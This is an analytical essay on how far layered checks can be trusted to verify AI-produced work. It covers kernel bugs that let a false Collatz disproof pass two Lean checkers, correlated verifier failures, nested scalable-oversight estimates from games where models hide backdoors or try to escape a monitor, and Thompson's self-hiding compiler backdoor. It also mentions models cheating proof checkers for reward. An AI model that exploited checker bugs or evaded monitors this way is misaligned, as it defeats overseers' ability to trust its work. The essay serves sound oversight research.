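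The postmortem argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz disproof needed two different bugs in two programs. That is reasonable if users keep both programs up to date. The other faults support it too, since nanoda would have caught several that Lean's own kernel could not.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the common argument that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good reason to expect a second kernel to catch accidental errors. It is a weaker defence against deliberate attack, because a single proof can exploit a different bug in each kernel, as the Collatz disproof did. Adding a kernel helps only if the attacker can't find a usable bug in it, or can't exploit all the bugs in one proof.

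The Arena is an attempt to make that harder. By late 2026 it listed 36 checkers, written in languages including Haskell, COBOL and assembly. It runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs and a larger number of valid ones. It ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, so speed can't make up for a false acceptance.

Lean's official kernel, nanoda and 25 other checkers accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs. The remaining nine accepted between one and six each. Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, which resembles the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. However, judging by their names, some of the six appear to be variants of one another.

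The checkers also provide fewer independent checks than their number suggests, because some share code, and copied code keeps the original's mistakes unless someone corrects them. The official kernel appears twice, as a stable and a development version. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel in the Collatz case because its developers had ported the relevant code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes another checker that began as a copy of nanoda.

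The 97 invalid proofs test only for faults that people already know how to trigger. An earlier page for sonanoda shows it rejecting every invalid proof in the collection when there were only 49.

Outside attacks can go beyond this collection of invalid proofs, because a successful attacker creates a new one. Like other searches for faults, these attacks don't provide an estimate of how many remain. Several serious bugs turned up within a month, which suggests there were more to find, but the rate of discovery depended on how many people and AI systems were looking and how skilled they were.

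### The critique that the regress remains

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three people who proposed the coupling effect in 1978, are much more pessimistic. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) responds to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with proofs checked in Lean. They argue that "the infinite regress remains unbroken", because anyone who accepts the proofs must trust the model that wrote them, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system beneath it.

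This is partly mistaken, because a kernel makes it unnecessary to trust whoever wrote the proof, and the translation matters only where it affects what the final theorem means. But the rest of the chain does have to be trusted. The faults in Lean's runtime and in GMP were in software the kernel depends on, so a person who read every line of the kernel's logic could have missed both.

According to the postmortem of the Collatz case, the Lean and nanoda kernels had different bugs in different places, which contradicts DeMillo and Lipton's claim that nanoda failed because it shared Lean's blind spots. The August bug, which was in both kernels, would have been a better example. The distinction affects the remedy, because a new kernel by another author would probably have caught the Collatz disproof but can still contain mistakes that other kernels share.

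They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse". If one false theorem enters a shared library, any statement can follow from it, and nobody will read the millions of lines in which it is hidden. This reasoning is correct, but the error can still be caught without anyone reading the proofs. Once somebody discovers the kernel bug that let the theorem in, a repaired kernel can recheck all of Mathlib in about half an hour of processor time, and would reject a proof that depended on the bug. The danger is greatest before anyone knows about the bug.

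DeMillo and Lipton also predict that the volume of machine-written proofs will leave most flaws undetected. They give no estimate, and the events of 2026 don't settle whether they are right. AI systems produced more proofs than people could read, but they also found bugs that the kernels' developers had missed. DeMillo and Lipton's broader objection is that an unreadable proof gives mathematicians no understanding even if it is correct, but this doesn't affect whether an overseer can rely on the checker's verdict.

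### A wager on whether experts would notice

Two specialists in formal verification have bet $256 on whether, within a year, somebody will publish an AI-written Lean proof of an apparently significant result that passes comparator but turns out to be flawed. The flaw may be in the theorem's statement or in Lean itself. At least two experienced Lean programmers must have examined and discussed the proof and taken at least 48 hours to find the flaw.

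The person betting that this will happen expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean, because a proof checker gives a clear reward, and he argues that such training keeps producing models that cheat. He points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found all their Lean bugs on request or came across some while trying to earn a reward. He also learned from working in computer security that attackers find routes defenders never considered, including ones that exploit the physical behaviour of computer chips.

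His opponent writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. He agrees that more bugs will appear and that models will exploit them, but thinks experts would notice quickly. They can examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel usually looks odd in at least one of them. For example, writing the Collatz disproof's malformed data type as ordinary Lean code produces an error before it reaches the kernel. He also argues that the commands needed for most tricks are distinctive enough to find with a text search.

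He is less confident about very large proofs, since a model can write 100 million lines and a small trick could be anywhere in them. He also says he has given less thought to attacks on the theorem's statement. These are serious gaps, because people most need a kernel for proofs that are too long to read.

The result of the bet will be hard to interpret. The security specialist could win because of a misleading theorem statement, which wouldn't show that kernels are unreliable. His opponent would win if nobody detected a flawed proof, even though that would be the worst outcome for anyone relying on Lean.

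## How much assurance each added layer of checking gives

Running nanoda after Lean's official kernel can stop a false proof that the official kernel has accepted. Attacking the official kernel with an AI system stops no false proofs until the developers repair a bug the attack finds. More generally, adding a second verifier can lower the miss rate (also called the false-acceptance rate). Auditing the first verifier gives the overseer more information about its miss rate, but lowers that rate only if somebody repairs a fault the audit finds.

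In Hill's audit, the added tests raised the mutation score, but only the four repairs made the verifier reject bundles it had previously accepted. An audit can still be useful without a repair, because an overseer who learns that a verifier misses 10% of wrong work rather than 1% may stop relying on it.

Adding verifiers can also cause more correct work to be rejected. If work has to pass three verifiers, and each independently rejects 5% of correct work, about 14% of correct work fails.

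### Faults outside the fault model

In 1992 the computer scientist David Powell introduced assumption coverage, the probability that an assumption behind a design holds in the real system. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, gives the formula

P(system works) = P(system works | assumption holds) · P(assumption holds) + ε,

where ε is the chance that the system works even though the assumption is false. If ε is small, the system can't be much more reliable than its assumption.

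For a verifier, the assumption is that faults belong to its fault model. Let c be the chance that a fault does, and let m and u be the miss rates for faults inside and outside the model. Then

miss rate = c·m + (1 − c)·u.

Suppose the fault model covers 95% of faults, and the verifier misses 1% of those and all of the others. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1, or 5.95%. If the overseer cuts the miss rate on covered faults to 0.1%, the overall rate falls only to about 5.1%. If the overseer instead widens the fault model to cover 98% of faults, the overall rate falls to about 3%.

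Powell's own example concerns computers that back each other up. Each fails once in five years on average, and they have to work through a ten-hour mission. A design can assume that a failed computer simply stops, or it can allow for one that keeps running and sends out wrong data, which takes more computers. If 99% of failures are simple stops, Powell's model gives roughly these results:

| Design | Mission failures per million |
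|---|---|
| One computer | 228 |
| Two computers, one of which may stop | 4.6 |
| Three computers, two of which may stop | 6.8 |
| Four computers, one of which may fail in any way | 0.31 |

The third computer makes the system less reliable because any of the three might send wrong data that the design can't handle. It helps only if the computer simply stops in more than about 99.98% of failures. An extra verifier can't do this kind of harm if work must pass every verifier, since it can't approve what another has rejected. But as in the last row, allowing for more kinds of faults can add more assurance than adding another layer that allows for only a few.

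Mutants and seeded errors measure m, because they come from the fault model. To estimate c, the overseer needs faults from another source. Venkat and Anjali had both kinds, and their system caught about 88% of planted errors and 12% of natural ones, after allowing for answers it would have withheld anyway. If natural errors of the planted kinds were as easy to catch as the planted ones, those kinds made up at most 14% of natural errors (0.12/0.88). That estimate excludes any errors missed by the model that graded the answers.

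Without evidence of what share of errors the verifier's fault model covers, further auditing soon stops helping. Suppose an overseer knows that the verifier misses exactly 1% of the errors its fault model covers (m), but only that the model covers between 80% and 99% of all errors (c). If the verifier misses everything outside the model, its overall miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to 21%. Another audit confirming m would not narrow this range. The value of c can also change, because the system that does the work may start making other kinds of error.

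### Checks that miss the same faults

The usual argument for adding layers is that their miss rates multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion. That figure requires ten techniques that fail independently.

Reliability engineers often allow for common-cause failure, in which several checks miss a fault for the same reason, with a number called the β-factor. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines it as the probability that, if one channel of a system fails, a common cause has made the others fail too. If each of k checks has a miss rate of p, the chance that all of them miss a fault is roughly

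βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ.

The left-hand term is the part that the checks share, and adding checks doesn't reduce it. With p = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the results are:

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% |

The second check lowers the miss rate by more than seven percentage points, and the third by only about 0.6. All further checks combined can lower it by only another 0.05 points, because it never falls below βp, or 2%.

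A shared fault model is itself a common cause of failure. In the earlier example, faults outside the model accounted for 5 percentage points of the 5.95% miss rate. A second verifier with the same fault model would miss all of those faults too, giving a β of about 0.84. Adding it would lower the miss rate to 5.01%.

According to Littlewood, engineers had data for values of β from 0.07 to 0.4. The data were sparse and came from hardware. Values for verifiers could be quite different, because independently written programs, including those written by AI systems, often fail on the same inputs.

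Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as individual channels improve. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults, 2% for a shared reason and 8% for separate reasons. If developers reduce the 8% to 2%, each check misses only 4%, but β rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the two checks together still miss at least 2%. Littlewood found little hard evidence on whether this happens in practice. For language models, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a finding that errors become more correlated as the models become more capable.

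The overseer can't determine β by comparing the checks with each other. If q = (1 − β)p is the part of each miss rate that isn't shared, the earlier formula for disagreement between two verifiers gives 2q(1 − q) for wrong work, however large the shared part is. Two checks that each miss 10% with β = 0.2 disagree on 14.7% of wrong work, and so do two checks that each miss 20% with β = 0.6. But both checks miss 2.6% of wrong work in the first pair and 12.6% in the second. To tell the pairs apart, the overseer needs examples of wrong work identified without relying on either check.

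### Measuring a whole stack

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks that decide whether to block an AI agent's next action, such as deleting a company's database. It used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which the checks were supposed to block. One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

Two judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, and 5.2% got past both. Only 1.1% would have done so if the judges' errors were independent, and the difference corresponds to a β of about 0.46. By the formula, adding a third judge with the same miss rate and β would reduce that 5.2% to just under 5%. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, about what we would expect if their errors were independent.

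Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share that all the checks miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two judges above were worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth about 2.1.

A check's accuracy when used alone was a poor predictor of how much it added to a group of judges. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a person as misses), but they caught no harmful actions that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the harmful actions but caught a few that three judges had missed.

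These results concern a fixed set of actions that nobody had adapted to the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a collection from areas they weren't written for, and adding a judge helped less there. Yang also couldn't separate the effect of blind spots the judges shared from the effect of some actions being hard to judge. Estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

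Checks can also catch more faults together than they would if their errors were independent. Littlewood shows that this is possible in theory if designers force the channels to differ, so that what is difficult for one is easy for the other. As an extreme case, suppose half of a sorting program's wrong outputs have the right numbers in the wrong order, and the other half are in order but have the wrong numbers. A verifier that checks only the order misses half of the wrong outputs, and so does one that checks only whether the numbers match the input. If their errors were independent, a quarter of the wrong outputs would get past both, but none do. An overseer choosing a second verifier should therefore care less about its overall accuracy than about how well it catches faults the first one misses.

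### A second check that may be perfect

Because those faults are hard to find, an argument that doesn't require measuring how errors overlap would help. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) provide one for a special case in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

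For two ordinary channels, A and B, the chance that both fail is

p_A · p_B + Cov,

where p_A and p_B are their failure rates and Cov is a covariance. It measures how far the situations that are difficult for A are also difficult for B. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this term by giving p_B a new meaning, the probability that B is imperfect, in the sense that there is at least one situation in which it would fail. The argument then goes as follows:

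1. If B is perfect, the system never fails. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole and doesn't vary between situations. If p_A and p_B are known, A's failure in one situation is therefore no evidence about it.
4. The chance that the system fails is therefore at most p_A · p_B.

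In practice assessors don't know either probability exactly, and the same doubt may affect both. For example, they may worry that the engineers misunderstood what the whole system had to do. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into a separate probability C, and assume that both channels fail if the doubts are justified. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With C = 1/100,000, P_A = 1/1,000 and P_B = 1/100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. They consider random testing credible only down to failure rates of about 1 in 10,000, so the argument supports a claim five times stronger than testing alone.

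The common cause also limits how low the bound can go here. If P_A and P_B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be just over 1 in 100,000. British assessors often reject claims below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for any system, however good the evidence for its parts. Littlewood and Rushby draw on this practice when they choose C.

An Airbus flight from Hong Kong to London in 2005 shows why such caution is reasonable. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between the tanks, and the one that seemed healthier was in charge. That computer generated the right commands, but a fault prevented it from sending them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but another computer ignored its warnings unless both control computers had failed. Two engines stopped, although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew made an emergency landing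 in Amsterdam. The requirements for both the controls and the warnings wrongly treated a computer as healthy even if it could not send its commands.

An overseer could combine a language-model judge that misses 10% of wrong work with a short checker that has a machine-checked proof. If the overseer gives the checker a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 0.1% plus C. Training against the judge could push its miss rate towards 100%, but the bound would rise only to 1% plus C.

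The 1% is a degree of belief that the checker is imperfect, not the rate at which it fails. If the checker is imperfect, the bound guarantees no more protection than the judge alone, and up to 10% of wrong work could get through day after day. C, the chance of a shared misreading, may also be much larger than in a nuclear plant. In Maji's study of clinical trials, two readings of the same eligibility rules directly contradicted each other 26.4% of the time, so 1 in 100,000 would be far too low a value there. The argument is most useful where people can state the requirement briefly and agree on what it means.

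### A chain of stronger overseers

An overseer might use a chain of models instead of adding checks at one level. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

A chain of overseers fails if any step fails. If three steps each succeed 80% of the time, independently, the chain succeeds about 51% of the time (0.8³). Stacked checks work the opposite way, because they miss a fault only if every check misses it.

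Fewer steps aren't always better, though, because each then has to cover a larger difference in ability. Engels and colleagues model a step as a game, using the Elo ratings that chess players use. If the overseer has a rating of G at catching misbehaviour and the other model has a rating of H at getting away with it, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer wins 50% of the time when its rating equals its opponent's, and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Each model also has a rating for general ability, and both oversight and evasion improve with it.

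Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to both skills, and that between models of equal ability the overseer has an 800-point advantage. The target is 800 points more able than the first trusted model. A chain with n equal steps then succeeds with probability

(1 + 10^((−800 + 800/n)/400))⁻ⁿ.

| Steps | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 82.6% |
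| 3 | 87.3% |
| 5 | 88.3% |
| 10 | 85.4% |
| 20 | 77.9% |

Five steps are best in this case, though the last two add only one percentage point. With more than five, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller differences. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, a single step is best, but it succeeds only about 1% of the time.

To get realistic ratings, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and another has to notice it. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping from a fictional company. For a target 400 points more able than the first overseer, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps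 were:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks. The rates fall further as the target becomes stronger. For Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of differences in ability, but beyond that range a single step is best, because the attacker's results improve faster with ability than the overseer's do. More capable models were better at producing backdoors that worked, but not at disguising them.

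The calculation behind these figures assumes that both skills rise in a straight line with general ability and never level off. It extends lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to models available in early 2025. It measures general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, so the ratings partly reflect what people like. The models also cheated because their instructions told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently.

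Engels and colleagues did not run a whole chain. They measured single steps and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent, and they acknowledge that dependencies between steps could make the outcome better or worse. For three steps that each succeed 80% of the time, multiplying gives about 51%. If the overseers tend to succeed on the same tasks, the chain does better than that, and could succeed as much as 80% of the time.

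Each game also had a way to decide who had won. In Backdoor Code, for example, the attacker had to supply an input that triggered the hidden fault. In real use, an overseer that missed a backdoor would pass the faulty model up the chain as trusted, and the next step would start from that model.

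## Whether the regress of checkers ends

Every chain of overseers that Engels and colleagues modelled starts with a model that somebody already trusts, and no step in the chain tests that model. A sceptic can ask who checked it, who checked that checker, and so on without end. The sceptic's argument has three premises:

1. A verdict is trustworthy only if the checker that gave it is adequate.
2. An overseer can justifiably rely on a checker only if another checker has certified it as adequate.
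3. No chain of checkers certifies its own top.

If all three are true, an overseer is never justified in relying on a verdict, and adding another checker only changes which checker lacks a certificate.

### Whether reliance requires a certificate

An overseer can reasonably want an adequate checker before believing that work is correct, but doesn't need one to accept a rejection that comes with a witness, because the overseer can check the witness no matter who found it.

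It is true that no chain of checkers can certify its own top checker, because the last checker in a finite chain has nothing above it. Arranging the checkers in a circle doesn't help, because two checkers with the same fault can approve each other. Every overseer therefore relies on something uncertified, but a checker can be adequate without being certified.

The premise that reliance requires a certificate is the weakest of the three. An overseer needs some reason to rely on a checker, but another checker's approval is only one kind. The overseer could read the verifier if it is only ten lines long, compare its past verdicts with what happened later, or learn that many people have tried to fool it and failed. Any of these reasons could mislead, but each is some evidence even if no one has certified it.

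The premise also treats trust as all or nothing. An overseer who reads a verifier might be 99% sure that it is right. Doubts about the overseer's own reading might lower this by one percentage point, and doubts about that estimate by another half a point. If each further doubt lowers it by half as much as the one before, the total loss is less than 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 points, and the overseer stays more than 97% sure. If every doubt lowered it by a full point, no confidence would be left after 99 doubts. So the regress greatly reduces the overseer's confidence only if the doubts don't shrink, and whether they do depends on the checkers involved.

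### An evaluator's limited perception

Mahran's partition theory attributes the regress to the limits of perception, since only a sharper evaluator could certify where an evaluator's limits are. In Mahran's example, a worked solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge whose rubric covers only the final answer sorts them into ten pairs and can't tell the two solutions in a pair apart, no matter how long the rubric is. A second judge that reads only the reasoning can't tell one answer from another. Together the judges can distinguish all 20 solutions, so a pair can be sharper than either judge alone even when neither judge is sharper than the other.

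The theory assumes that an evaluator sees one case at a time, remembers nothing between cases and always responds to the same case in the same way. Mahran points out that two cases shown side by side count as a third case, and the evaluator's limits on single cases don't apply to it. An overseer who misses a flaw in a solution might therefore notice it when comparing that solution with a valid one.

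Mahran also counts an evaluator's tools as part of the evaluator. By that definition, a program that counts how often each number occurs in two long lists makes the person using it a sharper evaluator. The person can read the program and understand why its answer is right, so the help an evaluator needs doesn't have to come from a more capable mind.

The theory's main result is also less discouraging for someone testing a verifier than for someone testing a dangerous model. Mahran shows that tests of behaviour can establish that a system draws a distinction, but not that it is unable to draw one, because a capable system can imitate a weaker one. Such tests therefore can't show an overseer that a model is unable to design weapons. They can show that a verifier is able to tell correct work from wrong work, for any distinction the overseer can also draw, but not that it will keep drawing the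 distinction when nobody is testing it.

### The argument from Rice's theorem

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) derives the regress from Henry Rice's 1953 theorem. The theorem is about properties of what programs compute, such as "always returns a sorted list". Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

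Gumbau Mezquita then considers a tower in which each AI system supervises the one below:

1. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks sees only part of that system's behaviour, so the system can misbehave in the part it doesn't see.
2. A supervisor that avoids this weakness must be able to carry out any computation the system can, so it is a general AI system too.
3. Such a supervisor can also modify itself, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a system will still be safe after its next modification.
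4. Another supervisor on top has the same problem, so no tower of any height ends in a certificate.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that can decide whether any given program is correct. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is correct, and an overseer can reject every program that comes without a proof. The overseer will then reject some correct programs, but will never accept a wrong one as long as the proof checker is sound. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check any one fixed, finite system, though the check may take impossibly long.

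Whether a weak supervisor must miss something depends on how the supervisor works. Gumbau Mezquita's proof covers supervisors that judge a system only by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs, which the system's designer can know in advance. A proof checker instead reads the program and a proof, which can cover infinitely many inputs. Freivalds's test for matrix products draws its random numbers after the answer is fixed. The complete sorting verifier checks every output the program produces, so it is not limited to a set of test inputs. All three checkers are far simpler than the systems whose work they can check, and none has to modify itself.

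Self-modification makes certification harder, but not as hard as Gumbau Mezquita concludes. Suppose a program sorts lists of at most one number and refuses longer ones. Each modification raises the limit by one. The new version sets one number aside, has the old version sort the rest, and inserts the number where it belongs. The modification rule is defective because it turns any program that refuses even the empty list into one that returns nonsense. This satisfies the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, which assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, so no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether this rule will keep it safe.

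For the program that starts with lists of one number, however, the proof takes a few lines. If one version sorts correctly up to its limit, so does the next, and therefore so does every later version. One proof covers them all, even though each change alters what the program computes. This contradicts Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

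The argument does apply to an overseer that is itself a general AI system in continual training. Nobody can certify such an overseer once and assume the certificate will hold however it is later updated. Gumbau Mezquita adds that if an updated system starts work before its check is complete, it acts for a time without a certificate. Making the system wait removes that gap, but the delay could be long.

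### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar circle in laboratory science and called it the experimenter's regress. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. They could not tell whose detectors were good without knowing whether there were waves strong enough to detect, and they could not know that without a good detector.

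Some physicists tried to end the regress by sending pulses of known energy into the bars to see which detectors picked them up best. Collins replied that this assumes the pulses resemble real gravitational waves. Testing a verifier with seeded errors similarly assumes that they resemble real errors. Collins argues that the measurements alone did not end the dispute, and that physicists partly had to decide whose work to believe. His critics answer that physicists had ordinary scientific reasons for rejecting Weber's results, including mistakes in his analysis.

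Collins contrasted this with building a laser powerful enough to vaporise concrete. The builders can test the laser by pointing it at concrete, without needing a theory of lasers. The circle doesn't arise if people can agree on the result without first agreeing on the instrument. An overseer whose verifier grades the quality of scientific arguments is closer to Weber's position, while one who can run a program and compare its output with the input is closer to the laser builders'.

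Real-world outcomes can therefore end a chain of checkers, and they can expose faults that nobody listed. In Venkat and Anjali's example of a query that returned 2 sites instead of 213, a manager who sent supplies only to those 2 would soon hear from the others. But outcomes often arrive too late to prevent the damage. The crew of the Airbus learned that the fuel system had failed when an engine stopped. Some errors, such as a slightly wrong estimate in a report that nobody checks again, never produce an outcome that anyone connects with them.

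### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Software has a well-known version of the regress. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which a computer can run. Ken Thompson showed in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, how a corrupted compiler can hide from anyone who reads source code. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. When it compiles its own source code, it adds the instructions for making both changes. The source code of both programs is clean, and recompiling the compiler reproduces the corruption. Any tool used to inspect the executable may also have come from a corrupted compiler.

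This is more than a thought experiment. A virus discovered in 2009 infected compilers for the language Delphi, which then infected every program they compiled, according to Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Wheeler develops a countermeasure that needs a second compiler from another source. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler supposedly compiled itself, it works like this:

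1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new executable, call it X.
2. Use X to compile the same source code again. This produces Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

X will normally look very different from the suspect executable, because different compilers translate the same source code into different instructions. But if both compilers translate faithfully, X and the suspect executable do the same thing. They must then produce the same output from the same source code, so Y will match the suspect exactly. If the suspect contains hidden instructions that aren't in its source code and the second compiler hasn't added them, Y won't contain them and so won't match.

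Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions. These include that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input, and that nothing in the second compiler, the comparison tool or the computers they run on would make the result wrong. Wheeler also tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted, which the method exposed.

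People must still trust the second compiler to some extent, but using it as a separate check forces an attacker to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. Wheeler accepts that if people instead used the second compiler to build every new version, they would have "merely moved" the attack, because an attacker could then corrupt that compiler instead of the first. People can repeat the check with a third and a fourth compiler, and the attacker must corrupt each of them to stay hidden.

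The second compiler also requires much less trust than a compiler in daily use. It can be slow, lack most features and contain bugs, as long as it translates this one piece of source code correctly. Knight and Leveson found that independent programs often share mistakes, such as slips in geometry, but two compilers are very unlikely to contain the same elaborate back door by accident. A determined attacker might still put it in both, much as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exploited bugs in two proof checkers.

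A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source code. Somebody still has to read the source code to check it for anything malicious, and subtle back doors can be hard to spot.

### Places where a chain can stop

Yin proposes three places where a chain of checkers can end: the kernel of a system that can mechanically settle the question, a definition, or an agreed standard. Measurement is the clearest case of an agreed standard. A factory can check its scales against a reference weight, and that weight against a more accurate one, but the chain ends at the definition of the kilogram. Nobody can discover that the kilogram has the wrong mass, because the definition determines what a kilogram is.

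The two clauses that define sorting are the same kind of stopping place. Anyone who says that a list can be in order and contain the right numbers but still not be sorted is using the word differently. A definition can still be wrong for the job, for example if the user wanted names in another language's alphabetical order. A kernel is a weaker stopping place than a definition because it is a program that is supposed to follow the rules of a logic, and the bugs that AI systems found in 2026 show that it may not.

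Yin also requires the end of a chain to be independent of the system it is judging. A reference answer from another language model doesn't qualify, even if it comes from outside the system, because the two models may be wrong for the same reasons.

A chain of checkers can end with a fixed and objective standard that is still a poor one. One of Yin's own systems checked for signs that hidden instructions had taken over a language model. It compared the model's responses with a record of normal behaviour, and the chain ended with that record. When the inputs became more varied, the system raised false alarms on 92% of normal responses. Comparing each response only with normal responses to the same prompt reduced this to 30%.

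### A monitor with a reason to look

A checker may also fail because it doesn't try. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman designs a contract that gives a monitor a reason to look, even when looking takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor found.

Rahman's 2010 draft opens with an example in which Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she paid him for reporting mismatches, he could report one every night without counting. If she paid him the same whatever he reported, he would have no reason to count either. So on some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

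Rahman works out the payments for a similar case, in which a monitor checks whether a worker is working. Suppose looking takes effort that the monitor values at $1, and the employer secretly tells the worker to be idle on one day in ten. The monitor receives $1.11 for correctly reporting work and $10 for correctly reporting idleness. A monitor who looks earns an average of 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10, or about $2 a day, which leaves $1 after subtracting the value of the effort. A monitor who never looks and makes the same report every day also averages $1. The two options are equally good, so slightly higher payments make it better to look.

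Planted violations can be rarer, but the payment for catching one then has to be larger. If violations were planted on one day in 1,000, the payment would be $1,000.

Rahman answers the regress by dividing the monitor's possible departures from the instructions into two kinds. If a departure would change the pattern of reports in some situation, the employer can create that situation and make the departure unprofitable. If it wouldn't change the pattern whatever the worker did, the monitor is still catching the worker's violations, and nobody needs to prevent the departure. With a limited number of possible actions, this reasoning comes to an end and no further monitor is needed.

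The contract has practical weaknesses, since the worker could tell the monitor which days are tests and the employer must be able to make large payments. For unlisted faults, the most important limit is that the employer has to know what to plant. If Bob counted the banknotes without examining them, he would report every mismatch that Ann created by taking money but still miss forged notes for years. Ann could discourage this by putting forged notes in the till, but only if she had thought of forgery. In Rahman's model, the list of possible actions is complete from the start.

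Secret tests of this kind are common. Rahman mentions that American airport security adds images of bombs to its X-ray inspectors' screens. Such tests can keep a capable monitor honest and attentive, but they don't enable it to recognise a fault it would miss even with full attention.

### When moving the gap is progress

Every chain of checkers ends in something that nothing else has certified, so a remaining gap is no objection to any particular check. The relocation thesis counts against a check only if the new gap is as bad as the old one. An overseer can judge this by asking whether what now needs trust is smaller, more stable, easier to recognise as wrong, or open to more independent attempts to break it. If it is better in one of these ways and no worse in the others, the check has made progress.

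Wheeler's method passes this test, but Yin's system for solving mathematics problems does not. A language model broke each problem into smaller ones, an exact algebra program checked their solutions, and the model combined those solutions into an answer. The algebra program's checks had passed all 42 of their own tests. The overseer no longer had to trust the model's algebra, but still had to trust the model to choose the right smaller problems and combine the results correctly.

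| Is what now needs trust… | Compiler: from the executable to its source code and a second compiler | Mathematics: from the model's algebra to its choice of smaller problems |
|---|---|---|
| smaller? | Yes. People can read source code far more easily than an executable, and the second compiler has one job. | Not clearly. A wrong choice at the start can spoil the whole solution. |
| more stable? | Yes. Reviewers of a new version can concentrate on what has changed. | No. The model makes new choices for every problem. |
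| easier to recognise as wrong? | Usually. A failed comparison is obvious, though a back door in the source code may not be. | No. Noticing a missing case can take as much skill as solving the problem. |
| open to more independent attack? | Yes. Anyone can repeat the check with another compiler. | No. The same model chooses the problems and combines the results. |

On 20 problems, the system gave 16, 15 and 13 correct answers in three runs, while the model working alone solved all 20 every time. A system can therefore include an exact checker and still give unreliable answers. In some of the failures, the algebra program correctly checked a smaller problem that was not the right one. These results don't show that checking can never help, because the model alone already had a perfect score that checking could not improve.

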